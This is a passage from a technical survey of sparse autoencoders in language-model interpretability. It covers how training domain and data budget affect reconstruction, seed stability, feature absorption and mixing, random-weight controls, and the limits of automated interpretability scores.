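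The Pile latent in this test often responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared in a request. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful text is common enough in The Pile for the autoencoder to learn a latent for it, while harmful instructions are too rare.

The type of training data mattered more than the version of the model or the amount of data. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on The Pile. This fits Gemma Scope's finding that base-model SAEs transfer well to chat models. An SAE trained only on users' instructions (100 million tokens) also reconstructed the direction better than the Pile SAE, which was trained on four times as much data.

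### Why a narrow domain is easier to fit

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and training uses them to reduce the average error as much as possible. If a feature appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens and adds $s$ to the squared length of the activation when present, a latent for it removes roughly $ps$ from the average error. If we ignore overlaps between features, a dictionary of $n$ latents should therefore learn the $n$ features with the largest values of $ps$.

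Suppose a disease name appears on one token in a million in web text, and a programming keyword on one in ten thousand. With equal $s$, a latent for the keyword removes 100 times as much error as a latent for the disease name. In a medical corpus, the disease name might appear on one token in two thousand and the keyword never, so the disease name would get the latent.

Even very large dictionaries lack latents for some information the model can produce. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in an SAE with 34 million latents.

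#### Medical text

*Resurrecting the Salmon* presents its SAEs for clinical text as a way around this problem. They were trained on about 195,000 medical questions with their answers (roughly 50 million tokens), mostly from entrance and licensing exams. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, these SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at every L0, and they recovered more of the loss. It isn't clear whether the 15% to 20% means percentage points or a relative increase. If Gemma Scope's SAEs explained 70% of the variance, an increase in percentage points would give 85% to 90%, and a relative increase would give 80.5% to 84%.

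To assess interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent from 40 examples, and the evaluation measured how well the description predicted which other texts activated the latent. The score is F1, which penalises both missed activations and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports higher scores for the medical SAEs overall and lists examples from both:

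| Medical SAE | F1 | Gemma Scope SAE | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | The word "get" and its variants | 0.99 |
| Femur injuries | 1.00 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | The articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
| The enzyme catalase in identifying bacteria | 0.91 | Medical images and imaging | 0.91 |

The descriptions predict the activations equally well for both SAEs, with an average F1 of about 0.95 across the listed examples. But many of the medical SAE's latents are about medicine, while most of Gemma Scope's are about common words. The medical latents are more useful for studying how a model diagnoses illness, and F1 doesn't measure that difference.

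The comparison scores both SAEs only on medical text. Gemma Scope's SAEs were trained on general text, so the result shows that training on medical text helps an SAE reconstruct medical text, as training on chat helped with chat. It doesn't show that medical text is easier to reconstruct or that a medical SAE is better overall. A fuller test would also score both SAEs on general text and add a general SAE trained on as few tokens as the medical one.

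The uniform layout of the questions may also have increased the advantage, because the medical SAEs could learn it thoroughly. Testing on text the SAEs had already seen may have increased it further, since they trained on 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens, with no mention of a held-out test set.

#### Textbooks

Among the related work that Kissane and colleagues cite is an experiment on textbooks in single subjects, including mathematics, biology and physics. It compared three ways to adapt a general SAE on Gemma 2B to a subject with only 1 to 10 million tokens of text:

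- fine-tune the general SAE on the textbooks
- train a new SAE, an eighth as wide, on the textbooks alone
- train an equally small SAE to reconstruct only what the general SAE misses, and add the two reconstructions

The fine-tuned SAE and the new SAE preserved the model's predictions slightly better than the combined reconstruction. The new SAE performed comparably to one eight times as wide, which supports the view that a narrow domain needs fewer latents.

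But the fine-tuned SAE had learned hardly anything new. Its latents were so similar to the originals that the same texts activated them most strongly, and people would interpret them the same way. The improvement in loss came from small adjustments across the whole dictionary.

The SAE trained on the general SAE's errors found latents that were rarer and less similar to the general SAE's. Two people rated 100 latents from this SAE and 100 from the new SAE without knowing which SAE each came from. Both SAEs were trained on college mathematics. The raters judged the error-trained SAE's latents more specific to mathematics, although its predictions were slightly worse. Examples included latents for base cases in proofs by induction and for expressions rewritten in factorised form.

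#### What this implies for Othello

The Othello dictionaries had to cover only one board game, whereas Pythia's had to cover all of The Pile. If narrower domains are easier to fit, this difference should have lowered the error on Othello, so it can't explain why the error there was higher. But Othello may not be a narrow domain for an SAE, even with a vocabulary of only 60 moves. Random games lead to an enormous number of positions, and the dictionary has to cover whatever the model represents about them.

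### How much training data a dictionary needs

The medical SAEs outperformed Gemma Scope's after training on far fewer tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of data quantity separately in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of web text, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

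The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The middle columns show scores for SAEs with 16,384 latents, 80 of which are active per token. Sparse probing measures how well a single latent identifies a known concept, such as the topic of a text.

| Training tokens | Loss recovered | Automated interpretability | Sparse probing | Latents closely matched in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
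| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.732 | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.833 | 0.787 | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.835 | 0.729 | 28.9% |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.821 | 0.765 | (reference) |

Loss recovered hardly changes when the training data increase a hundredfold, partly because the measure makes differences between good SAEs look small. The share of the loss not recovered falls from 2.1% at 5 million tokens to 1.3% at 500 million, so delta loss is still about 1.6 times as high with the smaller budget. Ghosh and colleagues measure reconstruction by loss recovered, so these results don't show how much the FVU would change.

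The other scores don't follow a common pattern. Automated interpretability is highest at 50 million tokens in this configuration, and sparse probing goes up and down. ReLU SAEs on the same model became more prone to absorption with more data. Absorption occurs when a latent for a general concept fails to activate in some cases because more specific latents cover those cases instead. The score for avoiding absorption was on average 0.098 lower at 500 million tokens than at 5 million.

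The match with the reference improved most. Ghosh and colleagues paired the latents of each smaller-budget SAE one to one with the reference's latents, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. At 5 million tokens, the pairings already agreed for 67% of latents, but only 2.2% of latents were similar enough to count as shared. An SAE can therefore recover almost as much of the loss as the reference does, even when few of its latents closely match the reference's.

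#### Choosing which activations to train on

Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing activations for variety, always adding the one farthest from those already selected. With this method, loss recovered at 5 million tokens fell from 0.979 to 0.951 in the configuration above. The method gave higher automated interpretability than random selection in 79% of all their comparisons.

They point out that this method favours unusually long activations, which changes the training distribution. It also changed the sparsity. The SAE trained on the varied sample used 51 latents per token in the evaluation, against 80 for the one trained on a random sample. This is another case in which the same target sparsity during training didn't give equal L0. The lower L0 could explain part of the drop in loss recovered, and perhaps part of the gain in interpretability.

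### A misleading check on Qwen-Scope

Researchers who apply an existing dictionary to a new model or new data need to check that it still works, and explained variance is the obvious measure. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows how that check can mislead. Kazei studied why the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B sometimes refuses a question it can't answer and sometimes makes up an answer. The SAE came from Qwen-Scope, a public collection trained on base models.

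The SAE had an explained variance of only 0.50 at the layer for which it was designed. An early check gave 0.82, which suggested that the SAE transferred well, but it used activations from four blocks too early in the model. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream have much in common, so a dictionary can fit the wrong layer fairly well, and a high explained variance doesn't confirm that the SAE is applied to the right one.

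The SAE at the right layer still had some use despite its low figure. Kazei found that latent 2191 was active before every refusal, and added its direction to the activation just before the answer on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly. When the added amount was large enough, the most likely first word became a typical opening for a refusal, such as "As" in "As of my knowledge cutoff", on all 30 questions, compared with none when nothing was added.

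Kazei treats this causal test, rather than the explained variance, as the decisive evidence for the latent. The test is good evidence that the direction promotes these opening words, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the dictionary, because it uses one decoder direction and never replaces an activation with its reconstruction. Only about 30% of the altered answers became full refusals, while making the model start with "As", without changing any activation, produced refusals in 37% of cases.

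Low explained variance is a greater problem for negative findings than for positive ones. Kazei searched all 32,768 latents for one that marked made-up answers and found none. But the reconstructions miss half the variance, so the model could contain such a signal without a latent for it. Kazei limits the conclusion accordingly.

The 0.50 also can't be attributed to the change of model alone. Kazei measured it at the last token of chat prompts, which may differ from most token positions in the SAE's training text. Scoring the base model on the same prompts would help separate the effect of the model from that of the text.

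### Matching directions between dictionaries

Besides comparing reconstruction scores, researchers can check whether two dictionaries contain the same directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two directions of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. A value of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. An algorithm then pairs the latents of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize their total similarity.

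Directions can be matched between two dictionaries only if both describe the same activation space, so this method can't compare a dictionary trained on Othello-GPT with one trained on Pythia. Even when two SAEs are trained on the same data, some directions won't match, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. The baseline is therefore the match between two SAEs that differ only in their random seed.

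#### Two seeds on the same data

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this baseline on layer 12 of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, with 40 active per token, and was trained on 512 million tokens. They matched directions and also checked whether the matched latents were active on the same tokens. Their overlap score is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one.

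| SAE | Squared error | Mean cosine similarity | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| TopK with negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Negative values, plus a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Both changes, plus a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

For the ordinary TopK SAE, an overlap of 0.398 means about 23 of the 40 latents active on a token are the same in both runs. The directions look fairly stable, but the two SAEs often use different ones to describe the same activation.

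A small example shows how this can happen even with identical dictionaries. Take the directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation $x = (0.6, 1.8)$. Then

$$x = 0.6\,d_1 + 1.8\,d_2 = d_2 + d_3.$$

Both descriptions use two latents and have no error, so reconstruction error and L0 give no reason to prefer one over the other, even though they share only $d_2$. Nelson and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity can arise for general SAEs, and that it disappears in the limit of perfect reconstruction if the directions used together are sufficiently distinct and the data are varied enough.

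Lower error came with greater stability on artificial data generated from a known dictionary, where the design with the five-step encoder had almost no error and separate runs learned nearly identical dictionaries. On Pythia's activations, the same design had the lowest error of the four but was the least stable. Nelson and colleagues attribute this mainly to difficulties in training. Another possibility is that real activations aren't exact sparse sums of entries from any single dictionary, so several dictionaries can approximate them equally well.

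In the data-budget study, Ghosh and colleagues found that 28.9% of latents matched the reference closely after 50 million tokens, but without a second 500-million-token run, we can't tell how far that is below the best achievable match. The figure may also be inflated. In two of their three published example pairs, from ReLU SAEs, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which is unlikely unless the runs began from the same random values. If the other SAEs also shared a starting point, independent runs would probably match less well.

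#### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that dictionaries trained on different data should share their most common features, even though a change of random seed alone can change a dictionary. They assume that a model has one underlying set of "atomic" features, and that every activation is a sparse sum of those features' directions. Under these assumptions, a dictionary too small to hold all the atomic features should learn the most frequent ones first.

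More precisely, let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the $m$ most frequent. Under certain conditions on the data, a nearly optimal dictionary of size $m$ recovers feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. Two dictionaries trained on different data should therefore share the features that are frequent enough in both datasets.

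Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For principal components, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero, so the similarity of the datasets doesn't seem to explain the result. Features common in both datasets were more likely to match.

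The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't test the theory's numbers closely, because the theory doesn't give a value for $C$. If feature frequencies fall as the inverse square of their rank, for example, the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only as $\sqrt{m}$. For 16,384 latents, that is 128 times an unknown constant, far fewer than the thousands of matches Peng and colleagues found unless the constant is large. Their simulations also suggest that the guaranteed number is much too low.

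Some of the evidence of instability fits the theory, since rare features could vary between runs while common ones stay fixed. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the latents that change between seeds contribute little to reconstruction or prediction.

The overlap that Nelson and colleagues measured is harder to reconcile with the theory. Latents active on many tokens count many times in that score, so stable common features should raise it. Yet two TopK runs on identical data agreed on only about 23 of 40 active latents. The theory assumes nearly optimal dictionaries with suitable sparsity, and those conditions may not have held there. An SAE's simple encoder may also select poorly among similar directions. Whole-text vectors may also fit the theory's assumptions better than the activations of a model predicting the next token. Breaking down the overlap between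 seeds by how often each latent is active would test the theory more directly. The same could be done for Othello-GPT with several SAEs trained on its own games.

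## Why low reconstruction error does not show that features are meaningful

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately with latents that don't match the model's features. Poor training can cause this, but sometimes mismatched latents have a lower training loss than latents that match the features. Two such cases, absorption and mixing, are simple enough to work through by hand.

### Absorption

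Absorption affects pairs of features in which one implies the other. Every pig is a mammal, so a model that represents both properties activates both features on the word "pig". Suppose the features are perpendicular unit vectors, $m$ for mammals and $g$ for pigs. The activation is then $m+g$ on "pig" and $m$ on "whale".

An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs both words exactly, using two latents on "pig". A second SAE could give its pig latent the direction $(m+g)/\sqrt{2}$ and leave its mammal latent inactive on pigs. It would also reconstruct both words exactly, but with only one latent on "pig". If 20% of tokens are mammals, including the 5% that are pigs, L0 falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The L1 penalty on a pig token falls from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$.

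*A is for Absorption* (2024) shows an SAE learning this arrangement from artificial data in which one feature occurs only with another, and proves that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting. The mammal latent ends up activating on every mammal except pigs, but anyone who inspects its strongest activations will see whales and dogs and call it a mammal latent.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe the same pattern in language models. A latent for words starting with S might activate on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. To measure this, they train a linear classifier on the model's activations to find a direction for each first letter, and identify the latents that best predict the letter. When those latents supply too little of that direction, the absorption score is the share that other latents supply instead.

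### Mixing

Mixing is a more direct problem than absorption for anyone who judges SAEs by reconstruction, because mixing lowers the error. Absorption lets the SAE use one fewer active latent but leaves the error unchanged.

In a simple example, two perpendicular features of length 1, $f_1$ and $f_2$, occur together with probability $p$. Otherwise exactly one occurs, with each equally likely. The SAE has two latents, but only one can be active at a time.

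With the true dictionary, $f_1$ and $f_2$, the SAE perfectly reconstructs either feature when it occurs alone. When both occur, the SAE reconstructs only one, which gives a squared error of 1. The expected error is therefore $p$.

Now replace $f_2$ with the normalised sum $s = (f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The SAE reconstructs $f_1$ alone exactly, and the pair exactly. When $f_2$ occurs alone, the best it can do is $0.5f_1 + 0.5f_2$, for a squared error of 0.5. This happens with probability $(1-p)/2$, so the expected error is

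$$\frac{1-p}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{4}.$$

This is lower than $p$ once $p$ exceeds 1/5. At $p = 0.5$, the wrong dictionary has a quarter of the true dictionary's error. But neither of its latents points along $f_2$, and whenever $f_2$ occurs alone, the reconstruction includes some $f_1$ that wasn't in the input.

Even when $p$ is below 1/5, the true dictionary isn't the best one. Suppose the second latent's direction lies at an angle $\theta$ from $f_2$, towards $f_1$. The expected error is then

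$$E(\theta) = \frac{1-p}{2}\sin^2\theta + p\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

At $\theta = 0$ the error equals $p$ and its slope is $-2p$, so a small tilt lowers the error for any $p$ above zero. The error is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 4p/(1-p)$.

| $p$ | Error of the true dictionary | Error with $f_1$ and the sum | Error at the best tilt | Best tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.225 | 0.079 | 12° |
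| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.117 | 22.5° |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.110 | 38° |

Mixing loses its advantage if the SAE can use two latents when both features occur. The true dictionary then has no error, while the mixed ones still reconstruct $f_2$ incorrectly because latents can't take negative values. Mixing reduces the error only when the permitted L0 is below the average number of features present, which here is $1+p$.

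#### The wrong L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Sparse but Wrong* that if an SAE's L0 is below the true number of active features, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected squared error. In one test on artificial data, an average of 2 features out of 5 were active. They started an SAE at the true dictionary with an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction when it tended to occur with them, and some of the opposite direction when it tended not to.

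A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 reached an MSE of 2.73, while the true dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an MSE of 4.88. Choosing the dictionary with the lower error at equal sparsity would therefore mean rejecting the correct one. Curves of error against L0 still show how many active latents a domain needs, but the dictionary with the lower curve may be less correct.

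An L0 that is too high also causes mixing. With an L0 of 18, the SAE still learned many correct latents, whereas with an L0 of 5, mixing affected every latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another synthetic test in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 active latents but only 23.4% with 50. Starting too high is easier to correct than starting too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still led to the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many latents wrong.

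Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. *Sparse but Wrong* estimates it from the overlap between dictionary directions, since latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing scores peaked near the same value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. However, some overlap curves are nearly flat over a wide range, so the method is better at showing that an L0 is too low than at finding the best one.

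This complicates comparisons at equal L0. If the shared L0 is too low for Othello but not for English, the Othello SAE will lower its error by mixing features. This would hide part of the reconstruction gap between the two SAEs and make the Othello SAE's latents worse.

### SAEs with random parts

Unlike the artificial tests, real models have no known set of correct features to check against. Researchers can instead replace a learned part of the autoencoder with a random one and see which scores fall. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this after a harder artificial test of its own.

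The test used 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and each SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

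A large dictionary can achieve low reconstruction error with the wrong directions because it contains so many. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. A latent with that direction can remove about 12% of the vector's squared length, and 19 other latents can reduce what remains.

Reconstruction and recovery were more closely linked on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial data with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the four designs ranked in the same order on explained variance (0.897, 0.844, 0.799 and 0.773) and on how closely their latents matched the true features (0.644, 0.441, 0.322 and 0.309). Reconstruction error can therefore rank SAEs correctly on some data. However, the latents of the third design matched the true features poorly, even though its explained variance was 0.80.

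#### The test on Gemma and Llama

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of partly random SAE:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction, and training adjusts only when each latent activates and how strongly.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, while its threshold and decoder direction can change.

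The main test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with 73,728 latents, and 500 million tokens of web text. These results are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Causal editing measures whether changing some latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, an edit might change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language spoken there stays French.

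| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also had an automated interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. About 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

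Korznikov and colleagues describe the baselines as matching trained SAEs on all these measures, but this overstates the baselines' reconstruction. The soft-frozen SAE left 45% more variance unexplained than the trained one, and the frozen decoder left 2.9 times as much. In 30 comparisons across three model layers, the trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance every time. It did significantly better on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Reconstruction error was therefore better than those two scores at detecting the random parts. But a researcher who saw only the soft-frozen SAE's explained variance of 0.785 would have had no reason to suspect that parts of the SAE were random.

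The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length 0.6, which could give it a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature. That would be a strong match, since two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that these latents have practically no chance of pointing straight at an arbitrary feature, but the latents could still be clearly similar to one.

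Stricter limits partly address this objection. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 restricted the learned part to a length of at most 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but the sparse probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

The frozen decoder has a different weakness as a control for interpretability. Automated interpretability scores depend on when a latent activates, which training could still change through the encoder. A good score would show that the encoder had learned to detect something, even though the latent's decoder direction is random.

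### SAEs on random models

Randomising a language model's weights tests whether a score reflects what the model learned or structure already in the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of each model with random weights. Some copies had the model's weights from before training, and others had random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights.

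In the control, the trained model received a new random vector each time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent representation. Interpretability scores on this control were close to chance. Scores on the random models were much closer than the control's to those on the trained model, especially for the largest models. Reconstruction measures were also often similar between the random and trained models.

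A random network still turns each word into its own consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for a particular word even if the network computes nothing useful. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers activated on a wider range of tokens than those in earlier layers, while in random models they still activated on only one or a few.

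Loss recovered can't serve as a check here, because a random model predicts text badly with or without the SAE. But *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* used a random-model control for its board-game models, and there the control did distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are often rare and tied to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare.

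#### Replies to the random controls

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with more measures. SAEs trained on the trained model did much better than those trained on the random one at sparse probing and at removing a chosen concept. For probing, the random model's SAE features were about as good as the individual numbers in its activations, or worse. Automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. They used a different scoring method from Heap and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results.

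Part of the gap in probing accuracy comes from the models rather than their SAEs. A classifier that used the whole activation reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so the random model's SAE had less information to extract. The 84% accuracy also shows how much information a random network preserves about its input.

Neither kind of control shows that ordinary SAEs have failed. If trained and random versions get the same score, the score can't be evidence of learning, but the trained version may still have learned something the score doesn't measure. Korznikov and colleagues call their result a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Heap and colleagues say SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones.

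Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the random-decoder control tests whether the SAE's learned directions matter, while the random-model control tests whether the model's learned computation matters. An SAE could pass the first test by learning accurate directions for individual words, yet give no information about how the model uses those words.

### Whether loss and sparsity predict other qualities

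SAEBench provides the broadest evidence on whether low reconstruction error means that features are meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 from 20 to 1,000, and scored them on eight measures. Their main reconstruction measure is loss recovered, so the results are not direct evidence about squared error.

The ranking by loss recovered at a given L0 often differed from the ranking by other measures:

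- Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, ranked fifth of seven on loss recovered when L0 was below 100. They were the best design on five of the eight measures in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200.
- Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than P-annealing SAEs but had more absorption.
- ReLU SAEs were the worst at recovering loss, yet the largest ones had the best single-latent probing scores of all when L0 was above 200.

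Larger dictionaries recovered more of the loss and had higher automated interpretability scores, but they also had more absorption, and most designs became worse at spurious correlation removal. In the spurious correlation test, a classifier learns from biased examples, such as male professors and female nurses. Researchers then delete the latents most related to gender and check whether the classifier identifies professions more accurately. If a large dictionary splits gender across many narrow latents, deleting 20 of them may not remove the gender information.

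Large differences in reconstruction were still informative. ReLU SAEs were clearly the worst at recovering loss, and they also did worse than every other design on absorption and on three tests of whether latents keep concepts separate. Karvonen and colleagues give no correlation coefficients, so their results show that the rankings disagree but not how strongly they are related overall. They call the trade-off between loss and sparsity necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

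The results also depend on the model. The Matryoshka design had an advantage in spurious correlation removal on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents the tested concepts less clearly. A low score on a small model, such as Pythia-70M or Othello-GPT, could have the same cause.

They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between the measures, which is lower than the value of about 200 from *Sparse but Wrong*. One reason is that automated interpretability scores tend to be higher at low L0. If *Sparse but Wrong* is right, SAEs also mix features most at low L0, so the interpretability score may not detect this mixing.

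### Interpretability and steering

If low reconstruction error did lead to interpretable latents, we might expect those latents to be more useful too, for instance in steering, where researchers add a latent's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable latents are more useful, using 90 SAEs that covered five designs at six levels of sparsity on each of three language models.

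They took the interpretability score from SAEBench. To measure steering, they had a language model judge whether the output expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. They then compared every pair of SAEs and counted how often the one with the higher interpretability score also steered better. The two rankings had a Kendall's coefficient of 0.298, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

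The relation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs. The coefficient was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at 160 and −0.22 at 520. Each level had only 15 SAEs, and only the first of these coefficients was statistically significant.

Wang and colleagues also selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 on a scale that goes up to 2. They report that the relation between interpretability and steering then vanished, with a coefficient of −0.07. But that coefficient relates interpretability to the percentage improvement from selection, not to the final steering score. An SAE that already steered well could improve by a smaller percentage than others and still steer better after selection. The result doesn't establish that interpretability is irrelevant among the selected latents.

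Good steering wouldn't prove that a latent matches a feature, either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where a direction has two parts. One is related to a concept but doesn't affect the output, and the other affects the output but is normally inactive. Adding the combined direction changes the model's answer through a route it wouldn't otherwise use.

### How automated interpretability works

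Many of the results above depend on automated interpretability scores. In SAEBench's version, as in the medical comparison, GPT-4o-mini describes each latent from passages that activate it. It then receives 14 new passages and uses the description to predict which ones activate the latent. Two come from the passages that activate the latent most strongly, two come from the other passages that activate it, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions.

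The mix of passages affects what a score means because it changes how well a judge can do by always answering "no". If none of the random passages activates the latent, that judge is right on 10 of the 14 passages, or 71%. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 activating and 50 random passages, so the same judge would get 50%. Heap and colleagues used a different task, in which they marked tokens in the test passages and asked the judge whether the marks were in the right places. Scores from these three methods aren't comparable.

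Random passages also make the task easy. A latent for one bacterial enzyme might get the description "medical text". That description is far too broad, but it still distinguishes the passages that activate the latent from most random web pages. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding hard negatives, passages that resemble the activating ones but shouldn't activate the latent.

The score also doesn't depend on the latent's direction. In the mixing example, the latent with direction $s$ activates exactly when $f_2$ is present. A judge could describe it as "$f_2$" and predict every activation correctly, even though half of the direction's squared length comes from $f_1$.

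#### Sensitivity

The passages that activate a latent don't show which similar passages it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test for these misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent and ask for 10 new ones like them. The sensitivity score is the share of new passages that activate the latent. The method doesn't use a written description of the latent, so a vague description can't cause a low score.

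Tian and colleagues tested a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth. Most of the interpretable latents therefore responded reliably. The true share of unreliable latents could be higher, because the researchers excluded rare latents and those that often failed to activate on shortened passages. These exclusions removed 79% of the sampled latents and probably favoured simpler ones.

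The new passages might have been poor imitations, so people compared them with the originals without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, even though they usually reconstruct better. Absorption would produce this pattern, because a wider dictionary can include more specific latents that activate in place of general ones on some inputs.

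### Why the judge may favour English topics

These problems affect every SAE, but interpretability scores could also bias comparisons between language and reasoning. A latent scores high only if it has a consistent meaning, a short description captures that meaning, and a judge can apply the description to new examples. Writing and applying the description may be much easier for English topics than for reasoning.

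If a latent activates on text about cooking, the judge can recognise the topic by reading the passage. The task is harder for a latent in Othello-GPT that activates when a certain square holds an opponent's disc. The input is only a list of moves, so the judge has to replay the game and track every flipped disc. If the judge gets the square right in 80% of games, even a perfectly accurate latent will score about 0.8. The judge also has to discover the rule from examples that may have no visible similarity.

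In written reasoning, a latent for the word "Wait" is easy to describe and recognise, but one that tracks whether an assumption made ten lines earlier still holds is harder, because the current sentence may not mention the assumption. Average scores on reasoning text could therefore be high because many latents respond to vocabulary, even if the few that track the argument score badly.

None of these studies tests this argument. Heap and colleagues' result supports part of it, since latents tied to single words scored well even when the model had learned nothing. But Heap and colleagues didn't compare judges' accuracy on topics with their accuracy on computations.

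A direct test of the judge would use artificial latents with exact rules, such as one that activates on every passage about cooking and one that activates whenever a certain Othello square is black. Both would be fully interpretable because their rules are known, so any difference in their scores would come from the judge. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in SAEBench, had to work from the text alone. A judge that could run code might do much better on Othello because it could replay the games exactly.

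People have the same difficulty when they look for patterns on a board, which may partly explain why the MIT students understood their Othello latents less well than Bricken and colleagues understood theirs.

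## Testing dictionaries against known board states

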